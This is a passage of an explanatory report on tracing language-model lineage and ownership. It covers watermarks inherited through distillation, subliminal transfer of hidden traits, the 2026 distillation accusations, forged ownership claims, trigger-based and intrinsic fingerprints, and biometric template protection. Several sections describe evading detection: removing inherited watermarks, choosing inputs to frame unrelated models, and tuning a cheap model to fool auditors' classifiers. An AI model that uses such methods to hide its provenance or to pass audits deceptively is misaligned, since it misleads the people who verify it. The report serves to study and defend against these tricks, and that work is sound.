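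- With access to the student's weights, they fed it marked text from the teacher and checked whether its prediction for each next token was green.
- With access only to replies, they sent the student instructions like the teacher's and scored only tokens that followed pairs found in the teacher's marked text.

As with the French watermark, scoring many tokens makes a weak preference detectable. The test with weights scored 225,000 predictions. With that many, a student whose predictions are green 25.4% of the time gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁵. The table shows how much of the training text had to be watermarked for the p-value to fall below 10⁻⁵.

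| Access to the student | Teacher's owner has the replies used in training | Teacher's owner doesn't have them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1% | 5% |
| Replies only | 1% | 10% |

These p-values are valid only if the investigator excludes repeated phrases from the test. A model often repeats phrases from its prompt, and if the prompt is marked, the repeated phrases are marked too. Before Sander and colleagues excluded them, the test on replies gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models never trained on marked text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another source of false alarms. Unless the watermark acts on each token separately, a model that was not trained on the teacher's outputs but has similar language patterns will predict green tokens more often than chance.

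The trace fades slowly with further training. For a student trained on 10% marked data, a second round of fine-tuning, on text written by people, raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. The number of preceding tokens that determine the watermark's green list had a much larger effect. When every training example was marked and the investigators scored 30,000 tokens from the student's replies, the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and 0.04 with four. Longer combinations of tokens recur less often in the training text, so the student learns less about each one.

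### A stronger test that needs only replies

A team at Meta that includes Sander and Fernandez has since developed a more sensitive method. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, look for the watermark in the way the student's replies would change a model's weights. The test works as follows:

1. Ask the suspect questions from one field, such as mathematics, and save the replies.
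2. Take a small, unmarked model and calculate how its weights would have to change to make those replies more likely. The result is a direction of change.
3. Repeat the calculation for the teacher's replies, generated once with its real watermark key and once with each of 999 decoy keys that its service never used.
4. Remove from each direction the part that unmarked models have in common, which reflects the subject and not the key.
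5. Rank the 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If the suspect never learned from the marked text, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to come first, so it does so one time in 1,000. This is the same kind of guarantee as Lineup's, and it requires no assumption about how unmarked models write, but the teacher's owner must generate replies under all 1,000 keys beforehand.

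Chang and colleagues trained 1,200 students, 50 from each of 24 models ranging from 135 million to 8.2 billion weights. The teacher was DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model with 14 billion weights, and each student learned from 1,900 of the teacher's worked solutions to math problems. The table gives the share of students that each test detected at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Preceding tokens that determine the watermark | New test | Test on replies from 2024 |
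|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 29% |
| 2 | 66% | 12% |
| 3 | 45% | 1.3% |

The new test was also more robust to an easy evasion. When the distiller sampled the teacher at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1, the older test's detection rate fell from 43% to 7% at a false positive rate of 1%, with one preceding token. The new test still detected every student. Quantising the student to 8 bits or pruning a tenth of its weights lowered the new test's detection rate by at most three percentage points.

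Chang and colleagues say that the test mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a distiller can escape detection only by giving up the skill it wanted. This fits the smallest models but not all the large ones. The students built on Qwen3-8B-Base solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems, but with three preceding tokens the test caught only 24% of these students.

The test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was marked, and it needed about 75% for a detection rate above 90%. The 2024 test had succeeded at 10%, but with about 50 times as many training examples and a watermark that changes the teacher's probabilities more. Detection also depends on the subject of the questions. With one preceding token and a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected all the students when it used new questions from the collection they had learned from, 74%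 with a different set of mathematics problems, 5% with programming questions and 1% with ordinary conversation. A low score on one subject therefore doesn't rule out distillation on another.

Further fine-tuning reduced detection the most. After additional training on general reasoning text, the new test caught 1% of the students. A test on their weights still caught 82%, though the researchers gave it the exact text that the students had learned from. A distiller can also remove the mark on purpose. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* that students can lose an inherited watermark and keep the ability they gained.

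Commercial models now carry such marks. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *How Claude's text watermark works* that future Claude models would watermark their text to comply with the EU's AI Act, using a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Chang and colleagues tested SynthID on one kind of student, a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. With three preceding tokens as context and a false positive rate of 1%, they caught 96% of those students. Results for code would probably be worse. According to Anthropic, the watermark acts only where several words would serve equally well, and code leaves fewer such choices.

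### Style, mistakes and shared web text

Students also pick up habits that nobody planted, such as naming the teacher when asked who made them. Anthropic says detection companies look for phrases that AI models overuse, such as "this isn't [X], it's [Y]", because the companies lack the watermark key.

Tracing is difficult because AI-generated text is now all over the web, and a developer who collects web pages for pretraining collects other models' habits too. Sander and colleagues add that crowd workers paid to write training examples have used ChatGPT to write them. A model can therefore pick up another model's phrases or name even if its developer never prompted that model.

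Wu and colleagues' Pythia comparison showed that shared training data can make one model look descended from another. They also prove more generally that if two different histories can lead to the same answers, no score calculated from the answers can tell the histories apart. Unusual shared mistakes are better evidence than shared style, but they can also spread through a public dataset.

### Hidden traits and shared starting weights

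In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a student model can acquire a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. The researchers instructed a teacher to love cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named cats as its favourite animal more often than it had before fine-tuning.

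Cloud and colleagues saw this with GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports their finding that teacher and student must share a base model. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the shared starting weights. The teacher's preference corresponds to some change from those weights, which also slightly alters the numbers it writes. Training a student with the same starting weights to write similar numbers moves its weights partly in the same direction, so it acquires the preference too. Training a model with different starting weights on the same numbers would move its weights in an unrelated direction.

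Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using Pythia models with 160 million weights. The developers of Pythia had pretrained several versions of these models from the same or different starting weights, with the data in the same or a different order. Tang, Anand and Paulo counted a transfer as real if the student was more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal. The table gives the share of students that met this standard and the median increase among them, in percentage points.

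| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not strictly necessary, but without them the effect in these models nearly disappears. In the OLMo models, the median increase was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and between 2.1 and 3.4 points otherwise, whether or not they shared starting weights. Sharing a pretrained model seems to matter more than sharing only its random starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer through number lists between OLMo and Qwen, which are separate model families.

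Number lists are an unusually narrow kind of training data. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits can pass between different models when the teacher answers a wide range of questions, and *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites similar findings for ordinary language. Distillation in practice uses this kind of text, so a trait could pass from one model family to another.

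The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher instructed to love wolves. With the same system prompt in training and testing, the share of replies naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but when they tested the student without the prompt, it was only 12.9%. The effect appeared when they trained a small adapter but not when they trained all the weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo got transfer by training all the weights of a Pythia model, so that result may not hold generally.

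A hidden trait would be a poor mark for catching a rival, because a rival usually distils into its own base model. Hidden traits matter more when tracing a defect within a family of models. If the software house behind Alder-Code fine-tuned its model on text from Alder-Law, a fault in Alder-Law could pass into Alder-Code even if the software house had removed every bad reply from that text.

### The accusations of 2026

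In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's replies. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | How Anthropic linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Metadata in the requests led to particular researchers |
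| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic also used IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

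All of this evidence concerns accounts and traffic, and Anthropic reports no test of the finished models. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the three companies collected Claude's replies, but doesn't show how they used them. DeepSeek's total is less than 1% of the exchanges, though it exceeds the 100,000 examples that Sander and colleagues used to fine-tune their student model. The counts come from records that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic says that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests, which must make some exchanges hard to attribute.

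The US government made the same accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI had accused Chinese firms of the same thing earlier in the year.

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They said the companies used routes including cloud providers, shared subscriptions and resellers known as "transfer stations".

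The agencies go further than Anthropic by linking specific teacher models to specific students. They say, for example, that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They give no test result to support this, and some of the links are doubtful. Their list of teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the agencies date the data collection to between late 2024 and mid-2025. They may have meant later versions of V3, but the list can't be right for R1.

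TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied the charges and said that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights". The Associated Press (2026) reported a further rejection by the Chinese government the day after the agencies' advisory.

China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest reply, after the accusations about Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* says that the charges "lack any actual evidence" and have no legal basis, and points to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is probably too short to pretrain a large model on Fable's outputs, but it could be long enough for a late round of fine-tuning, so the short interval weakens the charge without ruling it out.

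### The law and ordinary practice

The ministry added that many American companies have distilled Chinese models. Anthropic, one of its American accusers, agrees that distillation is widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about permission, since Anthropic bases its complaint on its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

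Copyright may not help the accusers much. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, a legal commentary from Monash University Malaysia, Karim (2026) argues that copyright protects only works by human authors, as an American court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. If nobody holds copyright in Claude's replies, training on them doesn't infringe copyright, at least under traditional doctrine. Karim adds that distillation copies a model's behaviour, and copyright doesn't cover ideas, systems or methods of operation.

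The legal basis also affects how much an accuser has to prove. Access logs can establish a breach of contract even if the company never trained a model on the replies. Someone who claims that Kimi K3 got its abilities from Claude needs evidence from the model itself, and finding Claude's text in the training data would not measure how much the model gained from it.

### What each kind of evidence can prove about a teacher

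| Evidence | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Similar weights | Which model the student started from | Who the teacher was |
| Answers closer to the teacher's than the starting model's are | The student probably learned from the teacher or from similar text | Whether the text came from the web or a public dataset |
| A watermark that passes into the student | The training data included text written under the teacher's key | Who collected the text, and whether they had permission |
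| A hidden trait | The two models may share a base | Nearly everything about a teacher from another family |
| Access logs | Someone connected with the company collected replies | Whether the company trained on them |
| A signed statement by the student's developer | The developer names this teacher | Whether it has left out others |

Of these, only the watermark links a finished model to text from one particular source with a known error rate. Its low sensitivity is useful in one way, because marked text that a developer collects from the web by accident will usually be too small a share of the training data for a test on the model's replies to detect. A test on the model's weights is more sensitive, so a positive result needs more careful interpretation. Marked web text will also become more common as other developers follow the same European rules.

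An accuser could strengthen its case by combining the access logs with the published weights. Sander and colleagues got their clearest results when the teacher's owner had kept the replies the student learned from. Anthropic evidently kept some of the exchanges, since it describes their contents, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax publish the weights of many of their models. Anthropic could therefore run those models on the replies it sent to the suspicious accounts and look for its watermark.

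The exchanges it reported in February predate the watermark, but membership inference might work on them. This method tests whether a model assigns particular texts a higher probability than it would if it had not been trained on them. Sander and colleagues found it effective on unmarked text when the investigator had the student's weights and knew precisely what data it was trained on. A company that trained on only some of the replies, or rewrote them first, would be harder to catch.

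## Guarding against forged marks and false ownership claims

An accurate lineage test can still mislead if the person presenting the result is dishonest. Three kinds of fraud need separate defences:

- **Framing:** a claimant says that an innocent model descends from theirs, although its developer trained it independently.
- **A competing mark:** someone who has copied Alder plants a trigger of their own in the copy and claims to be the original developer.
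- **Imitation:** someone makes one model's output look like another's, for instance to sell a cheap model under an expensive one's name.

### Choosing the evidence afterwards

Suppose a dishonest company wants to claim that it owns Birch. It writes 10,000 odd prompts, picks a reply to each at random from 256 options, and sends all the prompts to Birch. Each reply has a 1 in 256 chance of matching, so about 39 match by luck. The company discards the rest and presents ten of the lucky pairs as triggers that it planted long ago. Ten matches would be overwhelming evidence if the company had fixed those pairs beforehand, because the chance of all ten matching by luck would be 1 in 256^10, or about 1 in 10^24. They are worthless here because the company chose the pairs after seeing Birch's replies.

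A judge should require the claimant to commit to its evidence before the suspect model exists. This is necessary but not sufficient, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues found with image classifiers in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023). Separately trained classifiers share weaknesses, so a slightly altered picture that fools one often fools others. A dishonest claimant can use models it trained itself to collect such pictures, register them with a timestamp as its mark, and then claim ownership of a similar model that someone else releases later.

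Liu and colleagues tested this on six published schemes for proving ownership, without giving the claimant any access to the suspect model. Five of the six count how many of the claimant's 100 pictures get the expected label. The table shows those counts for models trained on two standard image collections and for Amazon's commercial Rekognition service.

| Suspect | Pictures that matched | Middle threshold | Strictest threshold |
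|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 models | 69% to 100% | 29% to 62% | 48% to 100% |
| ImageNet models | 73% to 97% | 24% to 65% | 32% to 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 68% | 3% to 56% | 2% to 59% |

Every false claim succeeded at the middle threshold, which averages the scores of real copies and unrelated models. Most succeeded even at the strictest threshold, which a judge sets from the lowest-scoring real copy. Some of these thresholds were very low because the honest version of the scheme barely survived copying, and a false claim can easily meet a threshold of 3%.

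Fingerprints that compare ordinary answers have the opposite weakness, because a claimant can choose questions that every competent model answers alike. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FIT-Print*, prepared unusually easy pictures and measured how far apart three such methods placed unrelated models. With ModelDiff and a collection of dog photographs, the distance between unrelated models fell from 0.131 to 0.093, below the 0.108 average for real copies. With Zest, unrelated models also moved closer together, but remained further apart than real copies.

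A judge can expose both tricks by running the claimant's evidence on several unrelated models that the claimant didn't choose. Evidence that would match any model will match those too. Controls are harder to find for a specialised service with few comparable rivals, but there are plenty of independent language models.

### Commitments and timestamps

A developer can fix its evidence early without revealing it by publishing a commitment:

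1. Before releasing Alder, the developer writes a file containing the hashes of Alder's weights, the triggers and replies, the number of matches that will count as proof, and a long random number. The random number stops outsiders from guessing the contents and checking their guesses.
2. It hashes the file and publishes only the hash, in a dated public log like Sigstore's.
3. In a dispute, it gives the file to the judge, who hashes it and compares the result with the log.
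4. The judge confirms that the entry is older than the suspect model, then tries the triggers on Alder, the suspect and some unrelated models.

A timestamp proves only that someone had the file by that date. A thief who takes the weights before the developer has published any dated record can publish one first, so the developer should begin logging during training.

A claimant can also publish thousands of commitments and later open only those that happen to match. Suppose each commitment contains ten triggers, each with 256 possible replies, and two matches count as proof. An unrelated model has about a 0.07% chance of passing each one, so 10,000 commitments would produce about seven false proofs against it. The judge needs either to know how many commitments the claimant has made or to require more matches.

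### Letting a hash choose the replies

A claimant who commits early may still pick replies that many models would give anyway. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) describes a Microsoft method that removes that choice. The developer writes a set of questions, ten in the main tests, and a list of 256 short replies such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". The developer then hashes each question together with the full set of questions and the full list of replies. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, determines the reply to that question. Finally, the developer trains the model to give those replies.

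Here is a set of three questions with invented hashes. In the last column, the developer has changed one word of question 3.

| Question | Last byte of its hash | Reply number | Reply number after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1f | 31 | 154 |
| 2 | c4 | 196 | 62 |
| 3 | 07 | 7 | 208 |

Every hash covers all the questions, so changing one word redraws all three required replies. This prevents a claimant from adjusting a question until a model gives the required reply. DAWN, one of the schemes that false claims defeated in the image study, also uses a hash to choose labels, but its hash ignores small changes to a picture. More than 88% of the claimant's altered pictures kept the same hash input, so the claimant could alter most of them without changing their labels.

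The guarantee applies only to guessing. If the hash function is secure, so that nobody can predict or steer its output, the chance of guessing the replies to all k questions is at most (1/256)^k, or about 1 in 17 million for three questions. Anyone who has the questions and the list can recompute the replies, so this step needs no trusted third party.

Russinovich and colleagues recommend a test that is much looser than the guarantee, because it accepts a claim when as few as two of ten replies match. They estimate its false positive rate at about 4.5 in 100,000, assuming an unmarked model gives the expected reply one time in 1,000, which is above any rate they measured. At the 1 in 256 rate, it would be about 7 in 10,000. Neither figure accounts for a claimant who keeps trying. At the higher rate, someone with a copy of the suspect model would need to try about 1,500 sets of questions, on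 average, to find one that passes. Their statement that nobody can forge a mark without fine-tuning the model therefore holds if all ten replies must match, but is too strong for a test that requires only two.

Requiring five matches would cut the chance to about 2 in 10 billion, but it would also make it easier for a thief to escape. When the researchers had GPT-4o reword a marked model's replies, only two of the ten marks were still recognisable. A better safeguard is to keep the low threshold for the suspect and also require a nearly perfect score on a version of the claimant's own model that the claimant published before the suspect appeared. A claimant who searches for lucky questions afterwards can't train them into that earlier release.

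The judge should also check the list of replies. The hash picks a position on the list at random, but if a claimant fills the list with phrases that models often use to begin an answer, unrelated models will match more often than 1 time in 256. Testing the questions on unrelated models would reveal this.

Chain & Hash also has the developer train the mark on examples that include random words around each question and a variety of system prompts. Without the varied prompts, telling a marked model to talk like a pirate made the mark disappear. With them, questions made of random tokens kept more than 99% of their strength under seven different system prompts, and questions in natural English kept 83% on average. Most benchmark scores barely moved, though Llama-3-8B lost 6% on a mathematics test when its mark used natural English questions.

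A claimant can use the mark to prove ownership only once. Each hash covers the whole set of ten questions, so the claimant has to reveal all ten to let a judge check even one reply.

### Two marks in the same model

Suppose a thief fine-tunes a copy of Alder, plants a second mark and publishes the result as Cedar. Both marks now work on Cedar, and both are genuine, because the thief did train Cedar. The judge can determine which mark came first by testing each one on the other party's earliest public model. Alder's mark works on Cedar because Cedar inherited it, but the thief's mark fails on Alder. Russinovich and colleagues resolve disputes this way.

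The comparison requires an early version of Alder that the thief couldn't have altered. If the developer kept Alder private and the thief leaked it, a logged commitment has to replace a public release. Liu and colleagues point out that a timestamp defeats several related tricks, including recovering the owner's mark and claiming it, adding a new mark, and extracting a fake one from the finished model. All of them require access to the model, which a thief normally gets only after the owner has committed. An undated signature on the weight files doesn't settle ownership, since a thief can sign stolen files too.

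### Encrypted marks held by an authority

Revealing a trigger in court lets the thief train it away before the next case. Xiong, Wu and colleagues, in *iSeal*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, avoid this by giving the secret to outsiders:

1. A registration authority draws a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, which allows about 3 × 10^38 possible keys. It uses the key to set up an encoder, a small separate network that scrambles text.
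2. The authority chooses some passages and gives them to the developer along with the encoder.
3. The developer trains its model to recover the passages from their scrambled versions, with error-correcting codes that can repair damaged replies.
4. In a dispute, a judge scrambles the passages, sends them to the suspect service, decodes the replies and measures how closely they resemble the originals.

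The claimant can't search for lucky matches, because they choose neither the key nor the passages and only the judge can send the test prompts. A thief who sees a few prompts and replies can't work out the rest, because the encoder isn't part of the stolen model. Xiong and colleagues report that their test recognised marked versions of 12 language models every time under more than ten kinds of attack, while the recognition rate of earlier methods fell to 0% when the thief trained the mark away or altered the replies.

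This depends on both the judge and the authority being honest. A corrupt authority could give a favoured company the key to another developer's mark, and outsiders could not independently detect this. A host may also find scrambled prompts easy to recognise and block, as GPT-5 mini did with the nonsense triggers of earlier marks.

### Targeted fingerprints

FIT-Print applies the idea of a prearranged answer to unmarked models. The developer first picks a target, such as a 256-bit logo made of 16 × 16 black and white squares. Without changing the model, the developer then alters a set of test pictures until the model's responses to them reproduce the logo, and registers the model, the pictures and the logo with a trusted verifier.

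The verifier later feeds the same pictures to the suspect and counts the bits that differ from the logo. If each bit from an unrelated model is a coin flip, the chance of at most D wrong bits out of k is

P = [C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, D)] / 2^k.

With k = 256, an unrelated model should get about 128 bits wrong. The chance that it gets 80 or fewer wrong is just under one in a billion, so FIT-Print accepts a match at 80 or fewer wrong bits. In the tests, all 48 reused models passed, with at most 58 wrong bits, and none of the 144 comparisons with independent models did.

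The one-in-a-billion figure applies to randomly chosen pictures, but a dishonest claimant would choose them carefully. Shao and colleagues tested this by tuning the pictures on independent models as well, and found that the error rates of unrelated models hardly changed. But their 144 comparisons come from only 48 models with four common sources, so they can't support a rate near one in a billion. Zhang and colleagues, who developed SELF, accept that targets make a false claim harder but think the risk remains.

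*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to fingerprint language models with multiple-choice questions. For each question, the owner picks an answer that the source model considers unlikely and adds text to the prompt until the model chooses it. The owner keeps the prompts private, counts how often a suspect model gives the recorded answers, and compares the count with a threshold set in advance. The method averaged an AUC of 0.986 across four model families, compared with 0.913 for ZeroPrint. But the researchers assumed an honest owner, and they found that pushing the source model too hard produces prompts that also sway unrelated models. A claimant could do this deliberately to frame someone, so a judge should also try the prompts on unrelated models.

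### Choosing the measurement

An intrinsic fingerprint has no key to steal, but a claimant can still choose the measure, the layers, the test inputs and the reference set, and any of these choices can make an unrelated model appear related.

REEF's scores depend heavily on the prompts. Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with the same seven unrelated models on five sets of them, and applying REEF's suggested threshold of 0.5 gives these results:

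| Prompts | Unrelated models above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0 of 7 |
| ConfAIde (privacy) | 0 of 7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 2 of 7 |
| ToxiGen (hate speech) | 6 of 7 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 7 of 7 |

A claimant could run all five and report only the last. Deliberately searching for favorable inputs works even better. HuRef's second score compares models through a set of tokens, and the SELF team searched for tokens that would make Qwen1.5-7B resemble Llama-2-7B. The similarity rose from 28% to 95% without any change to either model. HuRef's pictures of the two models also became alike.

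Methods that read only a model's weights remove the choice of inputs, which is SELF's main argument for its approach. But a claimant can still choose which layers to compare, and SELF works with a model's first eight layers but not with its last eight. The people who accused Upstage and Huawei also picked their own measures. A judge can limit this freedom by using a method's published settings and choosing the reference models independently. A claimant who wants different settings should have to justify them on models of known ancestry before anyone measures the suspect model.

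Xiong and colleagues also object that anyone with access to a model can extract its intrinsic fingerprint and claim the model as their own. This is a sound objection to using a fingerprint as proof of ownership, but it doesn't affect a claim about descent, because the similarity between Alder and Cedar is the same whoever measures it. Release records or a logged commitment can show who owns Alder.

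### Which model came first

Because a similarity score is the same in both directions, a thief could present Cedar's closeness to Alder as proof that Alder came from Cedar. The judge needs other evidence to determine which model came from the other.

Release dates are the easiest evidence of which model was derived from the other, and they usually suffice when both developers published their models openly. They can mislead when one model was private. If an employee leaks Alder and a thief publishes Cedar before Alder's official release, the dates make Alder look like the derivative.

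Archived training checkpoints are stronger evidence. Alder's developer can produce a series that begins with random weights, whereas the thief's earliest genuine checkpoint would already resemble Alder. A thief might try to invent an earlier history, so hashes logged during training make the archive more convincing. An embedded mark can also show which model descends from the other, because descendants inherit the mark and ancestors lack it.

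If the supposed parent's developer kept none of these records, a high similarity score supports only the claim that the two models are related.

### Imitating or escaping a fingerprint

Imitating another model's answers is much easier than imitating its weights. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, studied a provider that charges for a strong model but serves a weaker one, lightly fine-tuned to pass its customers' tests. They prove that light fine-tuning can't make a lower-capacity weight matrix match a higher-capacity one on every input. This suggests that perfect imitation is impossible, although the proof doesn't cover a whole model. But customers send only a few questions, often of one kind, and judge the replies with a small classifier, so the imitation only has to fool that classifier on those questions.

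In the experiments, the tuned models consistently passed representative tests and remained useful for ordinary requests. When the auditors changed their tests, the provider could tune the model again. The researchers assumed that the provider knew the type of question and the classifier, but not the exact questions, because a credible audit has to publish its method. An auditor can publish its method but keep the questions secret until after the test, releasing only their hash beforehand. It should also draw the questions from a wide range of subjects, because keeping individual questions secret doesn't help if the provider can predict their type. Some imitation needs no tuning, since a substitute model can pick up another model's style from earlier turns in a conversation.

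Weights have so far been harder to imitate. SELF reports an attempt to train Llama-2-7B until its fingerprint matched that of Qwen2.5-7B. The two fingerprints started 57.4 apart, and after 15 steps the altered model's was still about 52.7 from Qwen's and only 6.1 from the original Llama's. By then the model's predictions had become very poor, as they had when the goal was only to evade SELF.

A model's token scores all lie on an ellipse that is also hard to imitate. Just before computing the scores, the model rescales an internal list of d numbers to a fixed length, which places the list on a sphere. The last weight matrix then stretches and rotates that sphere into the ellipse. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses this ellipse to identify the model behind a single set of scores.

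Suppose d = 2 and a model stretches the first direction by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. The point (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and becomes (1.8, 0.8). The checker undoes the stretching and adds the squares, which gives (1.8/3)² + 0.8² = 1, so the point fits this model. For a model that stretches the first direction by 2, the sum is (1.8/2)² + 0.8² = 1.45, so the point doesn't fit.

Every known method of forging scores for a closed model starts by reconstructing the model's ellipse from the service's replies, and the computing time for that step grows with the sixth power of d. Finlayson and colleagues managed it for a tiny model with d = 64. At d = 4,096, the same calculation would take about 69 billion times as long (64^6). They can't rule out a quicker method.

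This trait can show which model produced a reply, but it can't trace that model's descent. It differs even between the finished Olmo 2 model and its second-to-last checkpoint, so a fine-tuned descendant would fail the check. The check also requires the service to return numerical token scores and the checker to know the ellipse's secret parameters, which a dishonest checker could use to forge scores.

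### What a sceptic could check

A third party who trusts neither side can verify different things depending on the evidence.

| Evidence | What the third party can do itself | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chain & Hash mark | Recompute the replies and try the questions on both models and on unrelated ones | When the claimant chose the questions, unless a public log or an earlier release shows it |
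| iSeal mark | Very little, because the judge sends the prompts and the authority holds the passages | The judge and the authority |
| Registered targeted fingerprint | Repeat the test and add unrelated models, once it has the prompts or pictures | The registrar's date |
| Weights of two open models | Repeat the measurement with its own settings and reference set | The records that show which model came first |
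| Answers from a closed service | Send its own questions | That the operator hasn't tuned the model to pass |
| Ellipse check | Nothing without the secret parameters | Whoever holds them |
| Signature on the files | Confirm who signed them | That the signer made the model |

Comparing weights gives a sceptic the most independence when both models are open, because anyone can download the models and repeat the test. When the suspect is closed, someone has to hand over its weights. Xiong and colleagues object that an accuser could then obtain a rival's model by making a baseless claim. The SELF team proposes giving a trusted verifier temporary access, only during an investigation. That protects the suspect's weights, but the verifier still needs to confirm that the files it received are the ones the service runs. It could run them on a set of prompts and compare the replies with the live service's.

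## Replacing an identity that has leaked

Biometric systems recognise people by traits such as fingerprints, faces and iris patterns. When someone enrols, the system measures the trait and stores the measurement, called the template, to compare with a new one at each login. A person can replace a copied password, but not the finger from which a copied template was made. At most, they can enrol another finger or eye, according to the international standard on the problem, ISO/IEC 24745, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). *A Fuzzy Commitment Scheme* (Juels and Wattenberg, 2013; first published in 1999) counts nine such changes for a fingerprint system.

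A model's intrinsic fingerprint is similarly hard to replace, because a developer can't change the weights of copies that other people have already downloaded. Biometrics researchers have worked on their version of this problem for more than two decades, and some of their solutions also work for models.

### What a protected template has to do

A well-designed system stores hashes of passwords instead of the passwords themselves. At login, it hashes what the user types and compares the results, which works because the user types exactly the same password each time. Hashing doesn't work for fingerprints because two readings of the same finger almost always differ slightly, and a single different bit gives an unrelated hash. Ordinary encryption doesn't solve the problem either, because the system has to decrypt the stored fingerprint template for every comparison, which exposes it.

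Rathgeb, Kolberg and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning in the Field of Biometric Template Protection*, give the standard's requirements for a protected template:

- **Irreversibility:** nobody can feasibly reconstruct the original trait from the stored record.
- **Unlinkability:** nobody can feasibly work out whether two stored records come from the same finger or face, so a thief can't match people across databases.
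- **Renewability:** the operator can cancel a record and issue a new one from the same trait.
- **Performance preservation:** the protection doesn't make recognition much less accurate.

ISO/IEC also defines revocability, the ability to stop an old record from passing any future check. Without it, a new record would be of little use, because the thief could keep using the old one.

### Storing a distortion that the operator can change

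*Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001) proposed the idea that became known as cancelable biometrics. The system distorts each biometric measurement in a fixed way and stores only the distorted version. It distorts every later measurement in the same way before comparing the two. If the database leaks, the operator chooses a different distortion and enrols everyone again.

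Rathgeb and Uhl (2011), in *A survey on biometric cryptosystems and cancelable biometrics*, distinguish one-way distortions from salting. A one-way distortion, such as folding a fingerprint image over itself, protects the original even if a thief learns the method, but it usually loses detail, which reduces accuracy. Salting mixes the measurement with a secret key. It keeps more detail, but a thief who has the key may be able to reverse the mixing.

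BioHashing is a form of salting. The key generates a set of random directions. The system multiplies the measurement by each direction, number by number, adds up the products, and stores a 1 if the total is above a threshold and a 0 otherwise. Suppose the measurement is (3, −1, 2) and the threshold is 0:

| | Directions | Totals | Stored bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key A | (1, 1, 1), (1, −2, −1), (−2, 1, 1) | 4, 3, −5 | 110 |
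| Key B | (2, 1, −1), (−1, 2, 1), (1, −2, −3) | 3, −3, −1 | 100 |

A second reading of the same finger might give (2.8, −0.7, 2.1), which produces the same bits as the first reading under each key. If the bits stored under key A leak, the operator switches to key B. Real systems store many more bits, so two records of one finger under different keys look unrelated.

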